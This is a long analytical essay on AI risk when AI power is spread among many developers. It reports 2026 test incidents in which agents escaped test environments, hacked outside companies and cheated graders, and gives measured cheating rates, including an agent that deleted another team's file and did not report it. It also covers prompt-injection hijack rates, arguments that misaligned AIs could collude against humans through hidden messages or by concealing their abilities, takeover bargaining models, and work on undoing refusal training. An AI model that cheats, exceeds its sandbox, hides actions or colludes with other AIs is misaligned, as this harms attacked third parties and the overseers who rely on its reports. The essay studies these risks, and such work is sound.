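Models from several companies failed in similar ways during security tests in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report break-ins by Meta and Google models. Both companies confirmed the break-ins.

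OpenAI's agents did something similar in July, when they escaped an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both believed the test environments were secure. In a separate British evaluation, agents built on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker).

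In these incidents, competition among four leading developers did not prevent a similar failure at each of them. The incidents are weaker evidence that the models share a misaligned disposition, because testers had asked the models to hack something and, in Anthropic's cases, had wrongly told them that the environment wasn't real. Human error was therefore part of the common cause, since several organisations gave capable models hacking tasks without containing them properly. Anthropic nevertheless judged its models' behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Nobody has published the number of similar tests that ended without a break-in, so we can't tell from these incidents how often each company's models would do this.

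The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December by the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, does provide rates. Gray Swan gave agents from 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and recorded how often they cheated. Faisal describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

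| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, but this uncertainty is far too small to explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table. Rates also vary widely among models from the same developer, with Google's ranging from 8.0% to 62.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, which suggests that a laboratory can reduce this behaviour considerably from one model to the next. The models' similarities therefore do not make them all cheat at the same rate.

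Different cheating rates don't prove that the models fail independently, since the more reliable models might cheat only in scenarios where the others do too. Whatever the overlap, though, all 20 models can cheat together in at most 0.8% of cases, the rate of the most reliable model, and at least one must cheat in at least 62.8% of cases, the rate of the least reliable. One careful laboratory can therefore make a great difference if a single trustworthy system is enough for safety, but the careless laboratories matter most if a single untrustworthy system is enough for disaster.

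Cheating on an office task is different from seeking power, and the measured rates of cheating may be too low. AISI uses a language model to look for cheating in its evaluations, and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. Goel and colleagues' work on judges suggests that monitors might overlook faults they share with the models they check, which could make some models look better than they are.

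Gray Swan also tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in ordinary content that an AI reads. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports that testers using 15 attacks hijacked two Gemini 4 models less than 3% of the time, with the Claude models close behind. The rate was 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for an open-weight model from Nvidia. The Gemini 4 models, Google's newest, nonetheless cheated more than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Models from different laboratories still have some different weaknesses, so having one company's model check another's could catch failures that either would miss alone.

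## Whether misaligned AIs would combine against humans

Misaligned AIs from different developers could make a deal to act together against humans, even if they didn't share a flaw. The argument for distribution assumes that they won't. Holden Karnofsky, Thane Ruthenis and Lukas Finnveden, who have written about AI takeover risk, think such AIs might do better by joining forces.

### What the AIs could gain

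Karnofsky argues that if AIs have goals that conflict with humans' and are willing to coordinate, a balance of power among the companies and governments that own them offers little protection. The outcome then depends on how strong the AIs are together, compared with humans. Finnveden, commenting under Kokotajlo's post, adds that AIs developed entirely separately might still all be misaligned, and might overthrow humanity and "divide the spoils".

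AIs have the strongest shared interest in attacking humans while humans still own most of what the AIs want. Suppose that humans hold 70% of the world's resources and three AIs hold 10% each. A war would destroy a tenth of everything, so if the AIs won and divided the rest equally, each would have 30%. If they would lose everything by losing the war, attacking is worthwhile when their chance of winning is above one in three. Now suppose that each AI already holds 25%, and humans hold the other 25%. Winning would still leave each AI with 30%, but the attack would be worthwhile only if their chance of winning were above 83%. Even a strong shared interest may not be enough to make the AIs attack, since each would prefer the others to do the fighting.

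In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Ruthenis objects to a plan that some people find reassuring, in which misaligned AIs supervise one another and humans reward them for exposing plots. Ruthenis argues that powerful parties who hate each other often cooperate to exploit weaker ones, as oligarchs do with a country's poor and rival colonial powers did with native peoples. Ruthenis thinks the main reason is that the powerful can negotiate with one another faster and more often than with the weak.

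In Ruthenis's illustration, a member of a pre-industrial tribe offers to help one colonial power trap another in exchange for protection. The offer is good, and the colonisers go home to consider it. They then meet their rivals many times before they next meet the tribe. They hint at the offer to gain an advantage in other talks, which makes the rivals suspicious and the trap less likely to work. Eventually the rivals make a better offer, and the two powers combine against the tribe. Colonial powers did not always combine like this. Britain and France both recruited native allies against each other in North America, although those allies seldom kept their land for long.

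### Reaching a deal and keeping it

A coalition of AIs would need some way to communicate. Ruthenis suggests that AIs could hide messages in the phrasing of ordinary text or in slightly odd programming habits that people might not spot. Finnveden also expects them to find a channel. Tom Davidson replied to Finnveden that this would at best let AIs talk to one another as well as they can already talk to humans, who can make their offers openly. Ruthenis's point about speed partly answers this, because faster talks allow more detailed terms, though they don't ensure that anyone keeps to those terms.

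Existing AI agents provide some evidence. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes agents that coordinated without being asked to, and others with conflicting goals that tried to shut one another down. All of them were pursuing narrow tasks, which is very different from negotiating a division of the world.

To combine against humans, misaligned AIs would also have to trust each other, which is the harder requirement. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) defines a commitment problem as the inability to make credible threats or promises. This can prevent a deal even when both sides know all the facts and would gain from it. People get around this problem with tools such as credit cards and consumer protection laws, which let strangers trade without trusting each other. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) warns that intelligent agents are not automatically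 good at bargaining. They can still make incompatible threats, disagree about what is fair or misjudge each other's strength.

AIs might have ways to secure agreements with each other that humans lack. According to *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AIs might inspect each other's minds for dishonesty, redesign themselves so that other AIs could see they were trustworthy, or jointly build a new AI to represent their shared interests. Humans couldn't safely join such a deal, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

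*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by AI Futures Project, describes a cruder arrangement. A misaligned Chinese AI, Deep-1, gets a stolen copy of a misaligned American AI, Agent-4. The two form something like a merged company, with hundreds of thousands of copies of each spread throughout the Chinese laboratory so that neither can betray the other.

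These solutions might not exist when AIs first become strong enough to need them. If AIs can't read one another's goals any better than today's researchers can read a model's, they won't be able to build trust by inspecting each other. Ruthenis admits that building a joint successor is also a coordination problem, since each AI might try to bias the successor towards its own values. He still expects superintelligent AIs to solve it, much as countries sometimes agree on treaties.

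Davidson thought humans might be the more trustworthy partners, because they can back an offer with legal institutions that they want to preserve. Misaligned AIs planning a takeover would be planning to lie and break the law, so each would have reason to doubt the others. Davidson compared them to revolutionaries who turn on one another after winning. Finnveden answered that the AIs wouldn't rely on promises and would try to make sure that each still had bargaining power after the takeover. Davidson pointed out that humans could do this too. Finnveden doubted that a few individuals could do it without a government's help, because they couldn't give an AI secure legal rights or weapons.

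A deal also depends on how much the AI wants. An AI that wants as much as possible might accept nothing less than a large share of all future resources, and Finnveden thought it unlikely that humans would credibly offer that. An AI that gains little from extra resources beyond a certain point would settle for much less, perhaps a large sum in Bitcoin. Even if a generous offer would prevent a takeover, Finnveden thought there was less than a 50% chance that humans would make it. Davidson accepted that very capable AIs would eventually become good at pursuing useful deals and that humans might not, but noted that only a few people need to make an offer.

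People would also have to judge what an informer told them. Finnveden thought that at some level of AI capability, people probably couldn't tell which AIs were misaligned or which proposals would leave humans in charge. Davidson hoped for evidence that was easier to judge, such as a record of an AI trying to copy itself out of its developer's computers. The plotters would have fewer plans to choose from if they had to avoid everything an informer could easily prove.

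### When AIs would want humans as allies

A simple voting model shows how much the human position depends on strength. In the model, three AIs have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, and humans have a strength of 1. A coalition wins if it has more than half of the total, so it needs more than 5. The strongest AI can win with either of the others. The two weaker AIs have exactly 5 between them, so they need humans to beat the strongest. Humans determine whether a coalition wins only in that case.

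| Strengths of the AIs | Human strength | Needed to win | AIs that would win only with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2 | 0.9 | more than 4.95 | none |
| 4, 3, 2 | 1 | more than 5 | 3 and 2 together |
| 4, 3, 2 | 1.5 | more than 5.25 | 3 and 2 together, or 4 alone |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.5 | more than 5.75 | none |

If human strength falls from 1 to 0.9, any two AIs can win by themselves, so none needs humans. If it rises to 1.5, humans become as useful an ally as the AI of strength 3, because the strongest AI can win with any one partner. In the last row, the AIs are more evenly matched, as supporters of distribution would want, but any two can win without humans unless humans have a strength of at least 3.

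Adding rival AIs has no consistent effect on human bargaining power, which depends instead on how much strength humans keep. If there are ten AIs of strength 3, humans of strength 1 can break a tie between two camps of five. If an eleventh such AI is added, one camp always has a majority without the humans.

In the model, a weak AI might also have reason to prefer human allies. Suppose three AIs have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, and humans have a strength of 1. The weakest AI can join the strongest AI, or it can join the second-strongest AI and humans. Either coalition has a combined strength of 6, so if the winners divide everything in proportion to strength, the weakest AI gets a third in both cases. But the strongest AI could overpower it afterwards. In the coalition with humans, no member has more than half of the strength, so the weakest AI would be safer, provided that winning didn't change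 the members' relative strengths.

A commenter under *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* expects the AIs to line up against humans anyway, because that is the most obvious way to divide the parties. If humans and most of the AIs combined against one AI, the commenter asks, who would be "voted off the island next"? The same question applies to a coalition of AIs, because once humans were gone, any two of the AIs with strengths of 4, 3 and 2 could remove the third.

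The first commenter under Ruthenis's essay predicts instead that AIs partly aligned with humanity would rally around it, as the Allies rallied around democracy in the Second World War, and that fully misaligned AIs would form an opposing coalition out of necessity. This depends on some AIs being at least partly aligned and on their side being strong enough. In the example, an AI of strength 4 that cared about people would win alongside humans of strength 1.5 but only tie alongside humans of strength 1.

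Real conflicts don't follow a majority rule, and allies rarely combine their full strength. But Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, reaches a similar conclusion with a model of bargaining. Let s be the share of resources that would leave humans as well off as they were before AI. Let e be the fraction of its output that an AI would lose without human cooperation, and c the further fraction that humans could destroy if talks failed. An AI that doesn't care about people will agree to leave them that well off only if

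e + c > s.

Suppose humans need 10% of resources, and e and c are both 6%. Together, e and c give humans leverage of 12%, which is enough to make such an agreement possible. If the AI's output doubles while the damage humans can do stays the same, c falls to 3%, and the total of 9% is too little. Competition between AIs for human partners can raise humans' share, but Mohseni finds that it can't raise it above e, the value of human cooperation. When AIs no longer need anything from humans, that limit is zero, however many AIs are competing.

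### Deals while power is shifting

Even when humans have something to offer, a deal may not last. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model from the study of war, in which two parties compete for a pot of resources. If each has a 50% chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of the pot, each can expect 40% of it from fighting. Any peaceful split that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both.

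Such a split may not exist if the two sides disagree about who would win. If humans put their chance of winning at 90% and the AI puts its own at 60%, humans will demand at least 72% of the pot and the AI at least 48%, for a total of 120%. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, humans and AIs have never fought a war, and many people may assume that AIs will always be docile.

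The other danger is a shift in power. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that humans have a 90% chance of winning this year and only a 10% chance next year. A war would destroy 20% of the pot in both years, and whoever wins this year keeps the remainder in both. If humans fight now, they can expect 72% of a pot each year, or 1.44 pots in total. If they wait, the AI could give them the entire pot this year, but next year it would have to offer only slightly more than the 8% they could then expect from a war. That totals about 1.08 pots, so humans do better by attacking now.

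Both sides would prefer a binding agreement that gave humans 75% each year. Over two years, humans would get 1.5 pots, and the AI would get 0.5 instead of the 0.16 it could expect from a war this year. But next year the AI could expect 72% from fighting, and would have no reason to settle for 25%. Humans can foresee this, so they don't believe the AI's promise to accept 25%.

Goldstein expects rapid progress in AI to cause shifts of this kind. Some agreements would also shift power directly, since accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI and winning the right to improve itself would strengthen it. Neither subject therefore offers an obvious compromise. Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities better and capping their growth. The analysis covers AIs of roughly human-level power. Goldstein says strategic models of conflict don't apply to AIs vastly stronger than humans, just as they don't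 apply to people stepping on anthills.

Mohseni examines a less violent version, in which humans can't fight AI but can stop the development of more capable systems. They will do so if they expect worse terms later, even when both sides would gain from continuing under a binding promise. Mohseni therefore recommends building ways to bind AIs to future terms while humans can still stop development. This is difficult because the terms must keep binding an AI that may become clever enough to escape them. Humans also have to know when to stop, and a very capable AI that expected them to stop would have a reason to hide its abilities.

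Shifting power is also a problem for coalitions of AIs. An AI that expects to fall behind its partners has the same reason to distrust their promises, and might look for human allies before it becomes too weak to be useful. If AIs can't hold one another to their promises, rapid progress could break up their coalition as well as their deals with humans.

### Law and trade

AIs might also decide that a takeover isn't worth the trouble. One commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that agents of limited power usually do better by obeying laws and compromising than by fighting. AIs could become much richer than humans by selling their labour, without risking a war. Humans would be easy to defeat, but for the same reason they would pose little threat, so defeating them would bring little benefit. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* observes that classic arguments for AI risk assume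 that AIs could take over very easily and by many routes. If a takeover is difficult, an AI may have less reason to attempt one.

The LessWrong commenter adds that AIs may have their own reason to protect the weak. Each generation of AIs will eventually become obsolete, so its members would be safer in a society that respects the property of those who can no longer compete. If AIs seize such property from humans, older AIs might be next.

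*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* replies that AIs could respect one another's property and ignore that of humans, just as people who see a farmer take a hen's eggs don't conclude that the farmer is a thief. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and predicts that its human residents would soon hold the real power.

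The reply weakens the argument from obsolescence, because AIs could easily adopt a rule that protected old AIs and excluded humans. It weakens the argument from risk less. As long as a takeover might fail and laws backed by humans can punish the AIs that attempt it, even an AI that cares nothing for people may do better by trading lawfully. Mohseni accepts that legal rights can support trade between AIs and humans, but only while an AI gains more from continuing to trade than from breaking the rules. If AIs stop needing what humans supply, the gains from trade disappear. Laws could then protect people only if something other than human power enforced them. If another AI enforced the laws, people's safety would depend on whether that AI cared about them.

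## How humans can lose power while AI power stays divided

Humans could also lose their bargaining power without any AI trying to take it from them. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano expected machine learning to make people much better at getting whatever they can measure, which isn't always what they want. A website's owner, for instance, can count clicks more easily than find out whether readers are better off. Christiano doubted that an AI catastrophe would begin with one malicious system quickly gaining a decisive advantage. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person, company or AI causes it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to economies, states and cultures together.

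### Why institutions have served people

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also simply because institutions depend on them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and the share that goes to paying workers has stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their wages and firms have less reason to make things for them. The change could start before AI can do the work, because people won't spend years learning a skill they expect AI to take over, and firms won't pay to train them. This makes replacing people more attractive.

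Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe outcome. In the mild one, people live well on investments or government payments, but most economic activity no longer has much to do with what they want. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities even though the economy looks rich.

Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, fight and staff offices. Kulveit and colleagues think this need pushed states towards public education and wider political rights. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers, so they can ignore most of them and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. AI could reduce governments' need for citizens much further by generating revenue, running offices and replacing soldiers. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, so good institutions can outlast a government's need for its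 citizens' taxes, but Norway still needed its citizens to run the state.

Culture is the most speculative part of the argument. Ideas have so far needed people to spread them, and an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues expect this limit to weaken if AIs write, select and pass on much of what people read and watch. Their early example is Sydney, a moody and defensive persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in a model from Meta. Sydney did little harm, and one persona is weak evidence for a claim about culture as a whole.

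Changes in one area can speed up changes in the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. If this loosens the rules, they can replace more people. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can again afford what they need, but they now depend on the government for money, and it no longer needs their taxes.

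### Ten owners and no winner

Dividing AI among many owners doesn't remove these pressures, and competition between the owners can add to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten freight companies use equally capable AIs from ten developers, and every AI does what its owner asks. Each company charges $100 per shipment and spends $96, including $5 for managers who check the AI's contracts.

In the first round, one company stops the checks. Its costs fall to $91, so it can cut its price to $97 and still earn more than before. The others have to match it. In the second round, eight of them stop the checks too, and competition pushes the price down to $95. In the third, the nine companies that stopped the checks let their AIs make investments without waiting for the board, which saves another $3 per shipment and brings the price down to $92. The tenth company keeps people in charge throughout.

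| Round | Price | Profit per shipment, nine companies that give up human control | Profit per shipment, tenth company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 | $4 | $4 |
| 1 | $97 | $6 for the first to stop checks, $1 for the rest | $1 |
| 2 | $95 | $4 | −$1 |
| 3 | $92 | $4 | −$4 |

The tenth company must now copy its rivals or close. If its government orders every company in the country to restore the checks on contracts, even the most automated will have costs of $93, while foreign rivals charge $92. The government then has to persuade other countries to adopt the same rule, or its companies will lose business.

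No AI has gained on the others at any point. The nine owners who gave up control earn $4 per shipment, as they did at the start. Customers pay $8 less, so the change would probably be popular.

This outcome depends on the checks costing more than they are worth. If managers caught mistakes that would have cost more than $5 per shipment, or if customers would pay that much extra to deal with people, the tenth company could survive. Kulveit and colleagues expect oversight to cost more than it is worth as AIs improve. A monopolist that could keep charging $100 could afford the managers, so a concentrated market might be safer in this respect. But its customers would have nowhere else to go, and its owners could still choose to drop the checks.

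Critch describes something similar happening to a whole economy. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those without it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, too fast for regulators to follow, and form what Critch calls a "production web". Their goods are so cheap that nobody can easily prove in court that consumers have suffered. By the time people agree that the companies are working against them, they rely on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. Eventually industry uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

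In another version of the story, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In a third, some countries loosen their rules to attract the automated companies, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Critch gives every version the same ending to argue that if competition drives the process, correcting one company or AI won't stop it, because others will do what it was doing. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as align the individual AIs.

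The production web only partly illustrates gradual disempowerment, because nobody in the story knows exactly what the companies' AIs are pursuing. If every AI reliably did what its owners wanted, they could order it to leave the farmland alone, though owners who did so before the others might lose business. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance, on top of other dangers, that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. The stories show how that could happen, but they provide no basis for such a high number.

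### Safe agents in unsafe groups

Experiments with teams of AI agents test on a small scale whether well-behaved AIs form a well-behaved group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

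Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 had sepsis. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up to save money, and teams generally gave up more than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and at most about 5 for two other models.

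A second task was to build a news recommender that attracted many views without promoting misinformation. On this task, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a developer can't assume that a model that works safely in a team on one task will do so on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Teams tested the finished sepsis program less often than single agents did, and so noticed fewer of its dangerous mistakes. When an agent in a team noticed one, it was less likely than a single agent to try to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but explained the gap on the news task less well.

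Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Together, these measures made the sepsis teams about as safe as single agents. On the news task, they made teams nearly as safe as single agents for four of the five models and closed about half of the gap for Opus 4.6.

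The agents in these teams shared a goal. Agents that serve different users face a further problem, because their users want different things. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), agents divided a limited computing budget among researchers. Teams with one Claude Opus 5 agent per researcher achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent acting for everyone. Adding a lead agent improved the teams' results.

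These short office tasks are a long way from humanity losing control of its future, but they show that aligning each agent separately can leave nobody looking after the overall outcome. The remedy also required someone with authority over the whole project. Competing companies have no such leader, and an authority that could overrule all of them everywhere would be close to a singleton.

Groups of agents may also have abilities that none of their members has. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents. In their example, one agent organises a financial report and hands out the work to three others, which search for news, extract figures from company filings and analyse trends. None of the four could produce the report alone. They expect businesses to build such networks because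 cheap specialists are good enough for most jobs. They warn that people might not notice when a network became generally capable, and that testing each model separately could miss it.

Part of this argument is out of date. The paper cites evidence that most models couldn't complete software tasks longer than three hours, but newer models have far exceeded that limit, so general capability might appear in a single model first. Networks of such models would still need supervision, which the paper's proposals are meant to provide.

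Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade in controlled markets, partly sealed off from the internet and the financial system, with four layers of protection:

1. *Market rules* tie every agent to a legal owner, charge it for harm it causes to others, and make it put down a deposit that it loses if it acts maliciously. Automatic brakes slow or halt trading when activity surges.
2. *Entry requirements* keep out agents that fail safety tests or that people can't reliably switch off.
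3. *Monitoring* looks for groups of agents that suddenly gain abilities or accumulate resources.
4. *Outside regulation* settles who is liable for damage, requires insurance and limits how much power one group can hold.

The plan addresses the freight companies' problem. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so it could lose business. They suggest safety certificates that let an agent charge more. This would work if customers valued the certificates or if uncertified agents had nowhere else to trade. Otherwise, the pressure to cut costs would return. They also warn that powerful people, or a network of agents, could capture the market's controls and disable them or use them as a weapon.

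### Whether people could still act

People might resist losing power. Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts such as *Gradual Disempowerment* include feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that would slow it. Jedlička points out that new technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. Jedlička also expects countries to respond differently, and thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause an upheaval before such AI exists.

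This is a good reason to doubt a smooth and unopposed decline, but a weaker reason to expect people to win, because winning depends on what power they still have when they resist. The screenwriters could put pressure on studios because the studios needed scripts. In a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. If that is right, many workers would feel better off until just before they lost the power to strike. Jedlička accepts that suppressing a revolt could permanently set a society's course, and that people could lose control for good even without a conflict.

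Carl Shulman, an AI researcher commenting under Christiano's post, doubted that a world only partly under human control would last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as manipulative social media feeds. If they could no longer do this, they would go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano also thought people would probably solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he expected the gradual phase to be their last chance to act, and thought a takeover by robot armies might follow within about a year.

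Shulman's reply works best while people can still give orders and agree on which orders to give. The freight companies had aligned AIs all along, and any owner willing to lose money could have restored the checks. Aligned AI might help the owners negotiate a rule that binds them all, but they would still need someone to enforce it, including against foreign companies.

Ownership also gives some people a way to keep control. A fully automated company with an aligned AI could still spend its profits as its shareholders wished. That does nothing for people who own no shares, and it may not protect shareholders for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Suppose that capital earns 20% a year and an owner spends half of the return, while an AI-run rival starts with the same capital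 and reinvests everything. After ten years the owner has 42% as much as the rival, and after 30 years about 7%. The owner would have little reason to feel disempowered, because their own wealth would still be growing.

People can vote without having jobs or shares, and voters could tax an AI rival or forbid it to own property. Boaz Barak's argument that people can choose to keep their autonomy relies on this power. But an election result takes effect only if officials, police and soldiers carry it out. If AIs do those jobs, much depends on whether they obey the constitution or whoever is in office. Voters can settle this much more easily while people still hold most of those jobs.

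Laws can also come too late. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes extending constitutional checks and balances to AI, but assumes a liberal democracy that can already distribute power. It also reports that regulators pay most attention to AI systems already in use, when the effects of design choices may be hard to undo. Regulating earlier is hard when the harm is still small and the products are cheap and popular.

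Kulveit and colleagues therefore want to measure human influence while people still have plenty of it. They suggest tracking the share of major company decisions that AIs make, how much money AIs spend without supervision, how complicated laws have become, and whether elections still change what governments do. These measures could give earlier warning than wages or living standards, which might still be rising as people lose influence.

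## Releasing model weights openly

Open release is the most literal way to distribute AI power. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run, examine and retrain the model, and the developer can't take it away from them. The developer also can't see what they do with it, cut off people who misuse it or withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous.

Closed developers usually train their models to refuse harmful requests, screen inputs and outputs with separate programs, and ban users who misuse the models. AISI points out that a developer who publishes weights permanently gives up most of these safeguards. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but anyone who has them can often undo it.

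### Bostrom's analysis, nine years on

Bostrom published the first full analysis of openness in 2017. He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code and promptly publishing algorithms and scientific ideas. He reasoned that if everyone had the same algorithms, developers would differ mostly in computing power and data, so more of them would be close to building superintelligence when the first one did.

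He thought this closeness would make AI harder to control. If a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the AI otherwise works, a developer with a shorter lead can't do that work without losing the lead, perhaps to someone less careful. It could also lose its lead if its safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will skip the precautions.

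Bostrom expected openness to make it less likely that a small group would capture the future. He also thought safety work might benefit more from outside help than other research would. Developers get quick feedback about what a system can do but little about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety.

He was sceptical that a crowd of AIs would restrain any one of them. Competition among modern humans, he remarked, did little to help other hominid species. Openness might also make the AIs more alike, because laboratories would reuse one another's code. Some developers now also train their models on data generated by others' models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used data from other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training its own open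 model, Inkling.

Bostrom was writing in 2017, soon after OpenAI, which then hoped to lead the field, had promised to share its work. The leading developers now keep their weights private, and most open releases come from developers behind them. An open release therefore gives the world a model a few months behind the leaders' models, but not the means to train its successor.

The concentration of computing power has changed the argument most. Bostrom described computing power as fairly widely distributed, and thought a single company was more likely to gain a huge advantage through a breakthrough in algorithms than by controlling most of the hardware. If hardware became the main source of AI power, he expected influence to follow existing wealth and political power, including that of governments and ordinary people. But most of the world's AI computing capacity is now in the United States,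 and *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI buy so much computing capacity that start-ups running open models struggle to get chips. Sharing software now leaves the advantage with a few large buyers of hardware.

Bostrom warned that a laboratory might share its work early, when openness has few downsides, and stop when AI became dangerous, and his warning still applies. A policy that a laboratory can reverse is not a credible promise to share advanced AI. Even though nobody can recall weights that are already public, any developer can decide not to publish the next ones.

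### What an open model can protect

Open weights might help prevent one AI or its owner from dominating everyone else, because they guarantee access, let outsiders study a model, equip defenders and give customers an alternative. All four benefits shrink, by different amounts, when the open model trails the leading model and computing power is scarce.

Guaranteed access was tested in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day later. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, describes a Saturday launch for subscribers, and CAISI dates the open-weight release to the following Tuesday. People who had lost Fable 5 could then switch to a weaker model that nobody could withdraw. On an Elo ranking of agents, Fable 5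 scored 1,587 points and GLM-5.2 fewer than 1,356, which means GLM-5.2 would beat Fable 5 in at most about one comparison in five.

Anyone who downloads a model also needs a machine that can run it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights would fill 1.5 terabytes, more than the combined memory of 60 home graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, would need about seven such cards. People can rent computers instead, but the company that owns the computers can cut off their access.

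A downloaded copy gives people permanent access to today's abilities, but it also falls behind the frontier if developers stop publishing better models. If they stopped today, the leading model's advantage in the length of tasks it can handle would grow from a factor of 1.7 to about 8 in a year, at the rates Mozilla estimated.

A chip shortage hinders studying a model less than training one, because studying usually takes far less computing. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* credits open models with much of what researchers know about the weakness of refusal training. With access to the weights, researchers found that refusals can depend on a single direction in a model's internal activity, and that training concentrates refusals in the first few words of an answer.

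The lag between open models and the leading system matters more for safety research, because findings about an older open model help with the leading system only if both have the same flaw. Bostrom noted that a method of control might depend on the details of one particular AI, in which case outsiders with a different model couldn't develop it. Thinking Machines suggests giving vetted researchers access to a model's weights before publication. A closed laboratory could avoid the lag by doing the same with its newest system, but it would then choose who examines that system.

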